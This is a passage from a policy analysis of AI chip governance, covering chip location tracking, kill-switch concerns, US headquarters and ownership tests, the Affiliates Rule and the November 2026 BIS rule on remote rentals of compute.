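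Foster supports the bill and is the only person who describes the private conversation, so his account isn't very strong evidence. Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia officially presented it as a tool for large cloud companies to manage their equipment. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips and that customers can use its records to show BIS auditors where their chips are.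 EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software estimates location partly from communication delays.

Nvidia, the largest supplier, is about to require tracking from its customers, so the claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to defend. The association's other complaint, that nobody has tested it, is stronger. Honest customers who want to manage their own chips are a much easier test than smugglers. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed reports behind the software only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out older models such as the H100. The company also hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to an operator that refuses. And 100,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

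Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking can't work at scale because a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. That is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but it doesn't show that a regulator would fail to find the chip.

### Fears of back doors

A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get around a device's security, and a kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely. In August 2025 Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would find a way to use them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). China had by then accused the company of building back doors into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The accusation is commercially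 awkward for Nvidia whether or not it is true, because a foreign buyer can't easily inspect a chip for hidden functions and may not believe the company's denial.

A ping needs neither of these features, because the chip only has to sign a number, which doesn't let the server read the customer's data or stop its work. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the Act, says that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the sentence it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Commerce couldn't use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the sentence alone wouldn't prevent a company from installing one or Congress from requiring one later. Foster already plans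 a bill under which an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. A chip that won't connect without a government's permission has something quite close to a kill switch, so the critics' worry about where tracking may lead is reasonable.

The key that signs the replies would sit in a protected part of the chip that keeps customers' data safe even from the cloud company. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that opening a network path to this part would undermine its purpose. It also argues that attackers could target the landmark servers, of which a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500.

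Putting the signing function in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option, while building it into the hardware is the most secure but does nothing for chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. The protected part doesn't need its own internet connection, because the server that houses the chip can pass the challenge in and the signature out. New security-sensitive code can still contain mistakes, which seems a good reason to let outsiders examine it before millions of chips run it. An attack on the landmark servers would mostly stop compliant chips from proving where they are. That would disrupt BIS's checks for a while, but it wouldn't give the attacker access to anyone's training run.

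### A chip in the right place with the wrong customer

Even a perfect location check does not show who owns a chip, who rents it or what it computes. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would respond to a ping equally fast in either case.

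Every chip in the hypothetical Malaysian cluster would pass every location test, because the Chinese parent company can use them all without moving any. Similarly, a landmark server would have confirmed that the chips Speedmatrix reportedly ran for Alibaba in a Malaysian hall were where the company said, as long as they stayed there. Tracking would have helped only with the separate suspicion that some chips had left the country. Tavenner's smuggling estimate likewise covers chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent elsewhere, a practice that US export controls largely allowed until November 2026.

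Location checks would also miss a change of ownership. If the Singapore firm sold its chips to another company and left them in the same racks, the chips would keep the same keys and return the same replies. The sale might need a US licence, but BIS would have to learn of it from company records or an informant. The March version of the Act lets Commerce keep a register of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. A ping could confirm the location, but Commerce would still rely on companies to report the end user.

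Tracking also changes which government knows where chips are. With Fleet Intelligence, an American agency can locate chips in Malaysia without sending anyone there, because an American company makes the chips and sets the conditions of sale. The Malaysian government doesn't automatically get the same records. If a chip stops responding, however, BIS will still need Malaysian help to find out whether the rack is empty.

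## The case for governing whoever controls the compute: headquarters and ownership rules

Some people would rather govern compute through legal control, meaning authority over the company that holds, runs or rents it, because a location check can't show who is using a chip. They also argue that a rule tied to a place encourages companies to move their compute. If Malaysia starts to demand licences and audits, a company can send its next order of chips to Indonesia, whereas a rule tied to the parent company applies wherever the chips go.

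Headquarters and ownership rules also require fewer governments to agree, because one government with authority over the company or its suppliers can act alone. Location-based oversight needs most potential host countries to adopt similar rules, since otherwise the work will move to the country with the laxest ones.

The worry about relocation has some basis in fact. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, cites what it calls credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in a range of "uncontrolled destinations". The passage doesn't name the companies. But if the reporting was right, they could buy the chips through a subsidiary outside China without resorting to smuggling.

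### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

American export controls originally dealt with goods leaving the United States, but an AI chip may never enter the country. Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a finished chip can go from there to a server factory and then to Malaysia.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to US export law if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Practically every factory that can make advanced AI chips uses American design software and American machines, so practically every advanced AI chip meets this condition. Second, the item must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. For advanced chips, BIS (2023) widened the list of covered destinations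 well beyond China, and the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the list with worldwide coverage. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026, when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

If a Taiwanese server maker sells a server containing an H100 chip to a Malaysian company, the sale is subject to US law because of how TSMC made the chip, even though the seller, the buyer and the chip are all outside the United States. The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip falls into the most tightly controlled class. If the Malaysian company later sells the server to a neighbor in the same business park, US law covers that sale too, as a "transfer (in-country)".

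The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a claim to jurisdiction over the sale, but does not itself require a licence. Other provisions determine whether one is needed, based on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. A headquarters test is applied at this later stage. It would be of little use without the foreign direct product rule, because a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could order from Taiwan.

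The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended the same reasoning from chips to models. BIS proposed to treat a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as the direct product of the chips that trained it. The provision covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. A Brazilian company that trained one in Brazil on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Argentina. BIS removed the provision in November 2026, but it shows how far legal control can extend without physical presence. It also sharpens the dispute about a "genuine connection", since the developer, site and power supply in this example would all have been Brazilian.

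The foreign direct product rule works in practice because only a few companies make the chips and all of them have a lot to lose in the United States. It would be much weaker against a supplier that used no American tools and sold nothing to Americans.

### From a list of countries to a test of headquarters

The first controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on the chips' destination. A supplier needed a licence to send them to China or to certain companies on the Entity List. An unlisted Chinese company could still receive them at a subsidiary in Singapore.

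A BIS rule that took effect on 17 November 2023 extended the destination controls to more countries. It also began to require a licence for any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement applied wherever the company itself was located, so a Singapore-registered subsidiary of a Chinese group needed the same kind of licence as its parent in Shenzhen, even for a data center in Germany.

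The test survived a later reorganisation of the rules, but its status became unclear. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement from a section on end uses and end users into the paragraph containing a new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older headquarters requirement still applied, since it was now in the same paragraph as the abandoned one.

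BIS settled the matter a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It wrote that it was still enforcing the headquarters requirement, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The policy of non-enforcement covered only sales to companies with neither their headquarters nor their ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

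It is unclear whether Chinese companies took advantage of the confusion. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raised the possibility that they had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap, and cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. Any gap must have been shorter than 18 months, since even the AI Diffusion Rule's first day was less than 17 months before the guidance. BIS's legal argument seems sound judging by its own announcement, which had set aside only the *new* requirements, but a licence requirement does little good while exporters doubt that it exists.

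BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that, "until further notice", the guidance didn't require them to stop using or servicing their chips. It didn't define "bona fide". The assurance suggests BIS thought some data centers might hold chips that should have had a licence.

The guidance leaves most of the work of tracing ownership to sellers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to investigate the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever they operate. Under the older destination rule, a seller could learn most of what it needed from the shipping address.

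BIS has since applied the same test to people who only use the chips. A January 2026 rule on sales of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires licence applicants to list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. The November 2026 rule on remote access also uses a headquarters test.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: countries, companies and quotas

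The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt to combine location and legal control. It required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement according to both the destination and the company.

The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, formed the most favored group. Companies there could generally receive chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The exemption depended on headquarters as well as location, so a data center in Germany with a Malaysian ultimate parent did not qualify. The strict rules for Macau and the D:5 countries did not change. Every other country was in between, with limits on how much computing power it could import.

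The limits were in TPP. The table converts them to H100s at 15,800 TPP each.

| Who received the chips, outside the favored group and the embargoed countries | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the exemption for small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| One country, under ordinary licences | 790 million in total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| One company with "National" approval, in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

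A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could get its country's limit doubled. BIS set the limits for companies with National approval so that their clusters would stay about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

Companies from the favored group could instead apply for "Universal" approval, which let them build in most of the world without a separate authorisation for each country. In return, they had to accept limits on where they put their compute:

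- no more than 25% of it outside the favored group
- no more than 7% in any single country outside the group
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 500,000 abroad, of which up to 250,000 could be outside the favored group and up to 70,000 in Malaysia. To put 100,000 in Malaysia, it would have needed more than 1.4 million in total. BIS counted the computing power of the company's parents and subsidiaries together, so the company couldn't get around the limits by moving chips to a new subsidiary. These company-wide limits are perhaps the best example of what control-based rules can do that a host country can't. Malaysia could limit the chips on its own territory, but it couldn't make an American company keep half of its chips in America.

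The count covered only computing power that the corporate family owned. Under BIS's wording, a company that rented a cluster in Malaysia from an outside owner would apparently not have used any of its 7%.

The AI Diffusion Rule is also evidence against relying on legal control alone. BIS already had the headquarters test and could have let American companies put their chips wherever they liked. It decided against this because it thought sending abroad advanced models, or the means to make them, carried some risk of theft or diversion, even with an approved company in an allied country. A company's nationality doesn't protect its racks from burglars, dishonest employees or seizure by the host government.

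BIS never enforced the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the US congressional watchdog. By then the Trump administration had taken office and decided to abandon it. The Commerce Department complained that the rule would have harmed diplomatic relations by reducing dozens of countries to "second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a sanctions-screening company.

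The complaint was about the country tiers. The 2023 headquarters test outlasted them and has remained in place under two presidents, probably in part because it doesn't rank Poland or India as less trustworthy than their neighbors. Governing by company has that political advantage, although the Trump administration has since singled out five countries itself, including Malaysia and Singapore.

### The Affiliates Rule

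The headquarters test applies to every company from a listed country, whereas the Entity List applies to particular companies from any country. For years, a listing covered a company and its branches but not a legally separate subsidiary, unless BIS listed the subsidiary as well. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, BIS complained that listed companies could set up new foreign companies, which it then had to spend time and staff adding to the list.

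BIS, for example, listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, until March 2025. A supplier that checked only the names on the list could have missed the subsidiaries' connection to Inspur for two years.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the Entity List's restrictions automatically to any foreign company that listed companies own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The US Treasury already used the same threshold for its financial sanctions. The rule gives an example with four companies, here with a data center added at the end of the chain:

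1. Company A is on the Entity List, and BIS normally refuses licences for it. It owns 35% of Company C.
2. Company B is also on the list, but BIS decides its licences case by case. It owns 15% of Company C.
3. Company C is not on the list. Listed companies own 35% + 15% = 50% of it, so the restrictions apply. Company C gets the stricter terms, those of Company A.
4. Company D runs a data center, and Company C owns 50% of it. The restrictions apply to Company D as well, on the same terms.

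Once listed companies own at least 50% of a company, BIS treats that company as if it were listed and counts its whole stake in the next company, rather than multiplying percentages down the chain. Company D is therefore restricted even though the listed companies' combined economic share of it is only 25%, and Company A's is 17.5%. If Company B sold one percentage point of Company C, listed companies would own 49% of Company C, and neither Company C nor Company D would automatically be subject to the restrictions.

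Exporters had a duty to find out who owned their customers, and could be liable even for an honest mistake. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but couldn't determine how much, it had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an applicable exemption. BIS expected the restrictions on affiliates to produce only about 245 more licence applications a year. Presumably many suppliers would turn the business away rather than apply.

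### China's response and the suspension

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's commerce ministry announced much broader export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The ministry claimed authority over certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value or if they were made with Chinese technology. It also extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its control lists. China had, in effect, adopted both the foreign direct product rule and the 50% test. It had other grievances against Washington at the time, so the Affiliates Rule may not have been the only cause.

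Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments then agreed to suspend their measures for a year. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 and provided for its automatic return a year later. Shortly before the rule was due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will return in about five weeks.

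The episode weakens the claim that a government with legal control can act alone. The United States could restrict the subsidiaries of Chinese companies without any host country's consent, but it was still vulnerable to retaliation from China, which controlled something that American manufacturers couldn't easily get elsewhere. The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. China might also have retaliated against a rule based on location, though.

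The suspension has a limited effect on AI chips, because a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company still has a Chinese ultimate parent and so falls under the headquarters test. The suspension mainly leaves a gap for listed companies headquartered elsewhere. When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, for example, it had to name Speedmatrix separately. While the suspension lasts, the listing would not automatically cover a new Megaspeed subsidiary, which could be free to buy AI chips in a country where most buyers need no licence.

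### Moving the headquarters

The simplest way to avoid a headquarters test is to move the headquarters, which is usually easier than moving a large cluster. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

A company cannot escape a headquarters rule by opening a foreign subsidiary, because the test follows the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent. The parent itself would have to leave, which would be very hard for a group like Alibaba, with most of its staff, customers and assets in China and a government that could object. Moving is much easier for a start-up, which may also need fewer chips.

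A company that moves entirely out of China may not be a problem. If its managers, owners and engineers are all in Singapore, the Chinese government has much less power over it, so there is less reason to deny it chips. The difficult case is a company with a registered office in the Cayman Islands, a chief executive in Singapore and most of its engineers in Shenzhen. BIS doesn't explain in its May 2026 guidance how an exporter should decide where such a company is headquartered. A test based only on registration would be easy to satisfy on paper, while one based on where people make decisions would be harder to evade but also harder for a seller to apply.

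### Hidden owners and minority owners

Owners can also hide their stakes by holding shares through a nominee, who appears in the company register but acts for somebody else, or through companies in places where registers are closed to the public. BIS acknowledged in the Affiliates Rule that ownership structures are often opaque and that accurate data can be hard to get. It therefore requires a seller who is unsure about a buyer's ownership to resolve the doubt before going ahead. This is reasonable when the seller knows that a listed company has a stake of unknown size, but it doesn't help when a nominee is convincing enough that the seller has no doubts. The penalty for a mistake does at least give sellers a reason to look harder.

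Owners who disclose their stakes can avoid the automatic restriction by staying just below the ownership threshold. A listed company's 49% stake in a data center business doesn't trigger the restriction, even if the other 51% belongs to hundreds of small investors who never vote together. An owner's percentage of the shares can also differ from its percentage of the votes. If a listed company holds 20 of a business's 100 shares, and its shares carry ten votes each while the others carry one, it has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. A lender, or a customer that provides nearly all the revenue, may be able to give orders without owning any shares.

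BIS anticipated much of the risk that owners would disguise control by keeping their stakes below 50%. It described a significant minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that calls for further checks before a sale. It can also add a company to the Entity List individually, whatever its ownership, and it asked for comments on whether the 50% threshold was too high. A lower threshold would catch more disguised control, but also more companies in which a listed firm is only a passive investor. Owners could also keep their stakes just below a new threshold, such as 25%.

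The alternative is to ask who controls the company. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security moves toward this approach by telling data centers and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in the D:5 countries or Macau. This is closer to what the government wants to know, but it is less predictable, because two careful exporters could examine the same shareholder agreement and disagree. A sensible compromise would be to keep the ownership percentage as an automatic rule and require a licence below it when there is evidence of control. The Affiliates Rule came fairly close to this, though it left the seller to judge how serious a warning sign was.

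Even a perfect ownership test works only if it is applied to the right company. In the hypothetical Malaysian cluster, the Singapore firm that bought the chips could be entirely Singaporean, with no nominee or Chinese shareholder. The sale would have passed the 2023 headquarters test because the Chinese group rented the chips instead of buying them.

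## Renting chips from abroad: how remote access came under export control

The Chinese group in the Malaysian example could use the chips without a licence because, until November 2026, US export law did not treat renting computing power as an export. The rules on where chips may go and who may buy them therefore did not cover remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. BIS adopted this position in January 2009, when hardly anyone rented computers to train AI.

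### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the export rules applied to cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the provider isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. Export controls covered items, and computing capacity was a service, so providing it was not an export. Sending the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual would still be an export.

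BIS reasoned similarly about the data that customers produced on the machines. If a foreign customer downloaded that data, the provider was not the exporter, because the main benefit went to the customer. A trained model is data of this kind, so on this reading a cloud company did not become an exporter when a Chinese customer trained a model on its servers and downloaded the weights.

BIS also told the company that it didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. The main exception was that an American provider needed a licence for any service it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Even for missiles, the provider had to consider the user's location rather than nationality. The 2026 rule instead applies according to where a customer is headquartered, regardless of where its staff are.

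Companies could ship some computers abroad without a licence, provided that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them, even over a network. In part of its 2009 opinion, BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine was serving which user. That was sensible when a job might run on any idle machine in a pool, but it fits AI training badly, because a customer that rents a thousand chips for a month gets particular servers and the operator knows which ones.

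Five years later, another company asked about programs that customers use online without downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that this was not an export of software either, even if the user was a foreign government and the program contained restricted encryption. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that these opinions addressed particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But the industry relied on them as it grew. When BIS began to restrict AI chips in 2022, companies needed a licence to send advanced chips to Beijing, but customers there could generally rent large numbers of them in other places without one.

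### Data centers abroad and data centers in the United States

A Chinese company could rent American chips in the United States or in a third country, such as Malaysia. Both were legal, but BIS had much more power over rentals in third countries because the chips had to be exported there. It could require a licence for the shipment and attach conditions on who could use the chips.

Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (May 2026) that BIS had not historically used this authority. This is slightly overstated, because the Validated End User programme allowed for such conditions, and BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Neither affected an ordinary data center in Southeast Asia that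 had bought its chips without needing a licence.

BIS could attach almost no conditions to the use of chips in the United States, because a chip that an American data center buys and keeps is not exported. Tan notes that this is true even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. Export controls on the use of chips were therefore weakest in the United States, where the government had the strongest territorial jurisdiction over the hardware.

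There is good evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, but much less evidence that they rent them in the United States. Tan explains this by saying that the companies know the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. Performance probably isn't the reason, since developers can usually train in US data centers without losing much performance. But price or chip availability might be, so the pattern is only weak evidence that Chinese companies fear American surveillance.

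### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). As an interim final rule, it binds companies before the public has commented on it, and BIS may still change it after the comment period.

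Following an executive order, BIS uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. An "advanced SI model" is an advanced AI model, and the rule applies in the same way whether or not the model is superhuman.

BIS requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip that will be used for certain rentals. The rule still regulates what happens to the hardware, and BIS did not declare that renting is itself an export. This approach let BIS act without a new law and without formally withdrawing its 2009 opinion. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position but doesn't, on its face, entirely overturn it.

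A company needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such a rental. In US export law, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Suppose a new firm with no revenue orders 4,000 chips and names as its only customer a Singapore company that shares an address with a Chinese group's regional office. A server maker that shipped the order without asking questions would find it hard to plead ignorance. But a seller deceived by a convincing front company would have a reasonable defence. The rule is more lenient on this point than the Affiliates Rule, under which an exporter could be liable for an honest mistake.

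BIS applies the 2023 headquarters test to the user of the chips instead of the buyer, so a rental is covered only if it is to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The test covers the Singapore subsidiary in the Malaysian example but not a Chinese engineer who works for a Dutch company. Access can be "direct or indirect", so an operator that knows about the Chinese customer still needs a licence when it rents through a reseller.

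The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule applies to data centers "wherever located", so a customer gains nothing by moving its work from Malaysia to Germany. A rental in Ohio, however, generally needs no licence, because a chip that stays in an American data center is neither re-exported nor transferred in-country. US regulations define a re-export as a shipment between two foreign countries and an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Morrison Foerster explains that a foreign server maker can't rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

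The licence requirement applies when the rented compute exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, either at one data center or across linked ones. Linked data centers are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If an operator has 500 H100s for Chinese customers in each of two data centers, each provides 7.9 million TPP and together they provide 15.8 million, so the operator needs a licence only if the two are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping compute for customers from the listed places separate from the rest, and that the industry comment on how BIS adds up the total.

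If a data center goes over the threshold only after its chips have arrived, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. US regulations count a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if no chip moves. The requirement applies even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale. A Malaysian firm that bought second-hand servers from its neighbor could therefore need American permission to take on a new customer. This is the rule's boldest claim of legal control, and the one most likely to revive the argument about a "genuine connection".

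Data centers that already provided such services before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening the operators' future chip shipments, which may mean that it is less sure of its authority over services that began lawfully. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers significant but contestable.

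On 12 November, Reuters cited three unnamed people in reporting that some Chinese companies were asking overseas operators to reserve Nvidia capacity for them before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). If the report is right, the reservations may not have helped much, because the 90-day period is for data centers that were already providing the compute, rather than those with contracts to provide it next spring.

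The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a threat, so a Malaysian data center can keep running recommendations for a Chinese online shop or video app, however many chips that takes. For other customers, BIS will consider licence applications case by case, with no stated presumption that it will refuse them.

### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold of about 760 H100s equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Dividing TPP by the bit length of the operations gives the speed in trillions of operations a second. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

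7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is just under a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's strict requirements begin. Tan cites two reported rentals by Chinese companies. The table compares them with the threshold, assuming all the chips were B200s.

| Rented cluster | TPP | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s or 330 B200s (the threshold) | 12 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 months | More than 10 years |
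| 2,300 B200s | 83 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 9 days | 12 weeks |

A developer that trains at 8-bit precision gets roughly twice as many operations from the same TPP, which halves the times.

Tan reports an argument that individual rentals are too small to worry about, because 2,300 chips can fine-tune a frontier model but are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The table supports this only for the largest runs. A customer with 2,300 B200s could pass the EU's threshold in two months, and one with 15,000 could reach ten times that level in one quarter.

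The US threshold is low enough to catch both rentals, and a customer just below it would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That customer could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators, but would then have to make the clusters work together over slow links. The low threshold also catches companies that only want to run finished models, which BIS apparently intends, since it refers to "training or running". The drawback is a lot of licence applications for clusters that draw about as much power as a few hundred homes.

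### A test for the customer and a test for the country

The rule combines legal control with location. The restriction on renting applies worldwide and depends on where the customer is headquartered. Separately, BIS now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that someone there will divert them. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

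Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt from the country licence if the supplier files reports (monthly, according to Stan), but they are still subject to the restriction on renting. The table applies both tests to a new shipment of 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, all of which the operator plans to rent to one customer. None of the customers in the table is running a recommender.

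| Operator and site | Customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, with reports | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | No, with reports | Yes |
| Singapore company in Malaysia | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer | Yes | Yes |
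| German company in Germany | Chinese AI developer | No | Yes |
| American company in Ohio | Chinese AI developer | No | No |

The Malaysian bank can get its computing from an American company without a licence, but a local cloud company needs one to buy the same chips for the same hall. BIS evidently trusts American operators more because it can punish them at home. That is a reasonable judgment about enforcement power, but it is little indication of whether the local company is honest. The policy also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five countries whose cooperation BIS needs.

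The German and Ohio rows show the remaining gap. The customer and chips are the same, but no licence is required when the cluster is in the United States. Tan warned before the rule came out that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. They could also take the resulting model home more easily than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed, because BIS removed that rule's control on model weights at the same time.

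### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its permanent powers, so that BIS could require licenses for remote access as well as for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers.

Under the bill, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses an item subject to US jurisdiction through a network from a different location. Latham & Watkins explain that such items include everything physically in the United States, as well as American-made items and many foreign-made ones abroad. The chips in Ohio would therefore fall under BIS's authority because they are in the United States. The bill covers purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent access, so an operator that carelessly failed to check a customer could face greater legal risk than under the November rule's knowledge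 test. But the Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The bill would restrict rentals only once BIS wrote regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence, and BIS would have a great deal of freedom in writing them. The definition isn't limited to AI chips or to Chinese customers, so in principle BIS could regulate a German engineer's use of software on a server in Virginia. The Senate version, which gives some idea of the intended targets, mentions training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.

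The bill would probably also make the November rule easier to defend in court. When Senator Dave McCormick introduced the Senate version in December 2025, he argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone uses chips remotely to train a model. An operator challenging the rule could quote him. BIS would presumably answer that it is licensing transfers of chips, not access to them, but a statute would make that argument unnecessary.

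The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The current version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and in March it was before the Senate Banking Committee. Part of it may now become law through the annual defence bill. Faisal reported on 4 December that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills due to be added to the defence bill, contains language on remote access that McCormick supports. The act's main purpose is to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

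Faisal describes the language as aimed at Chinese companies that use chips in *overseas* data centers. If that is all it covers, Congress would be confirming what BIS did in November and leaving rentals in the United States alone. If it adopts the broad definition from the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could regulate domestic rentals too. Only the final text of the defence bill will settle which it does.

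### Should governments control renting at all?

Supporters argue that allowing rentals undoes a ban on sales, because a chip does the same work whether the customer owns it or rents it. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

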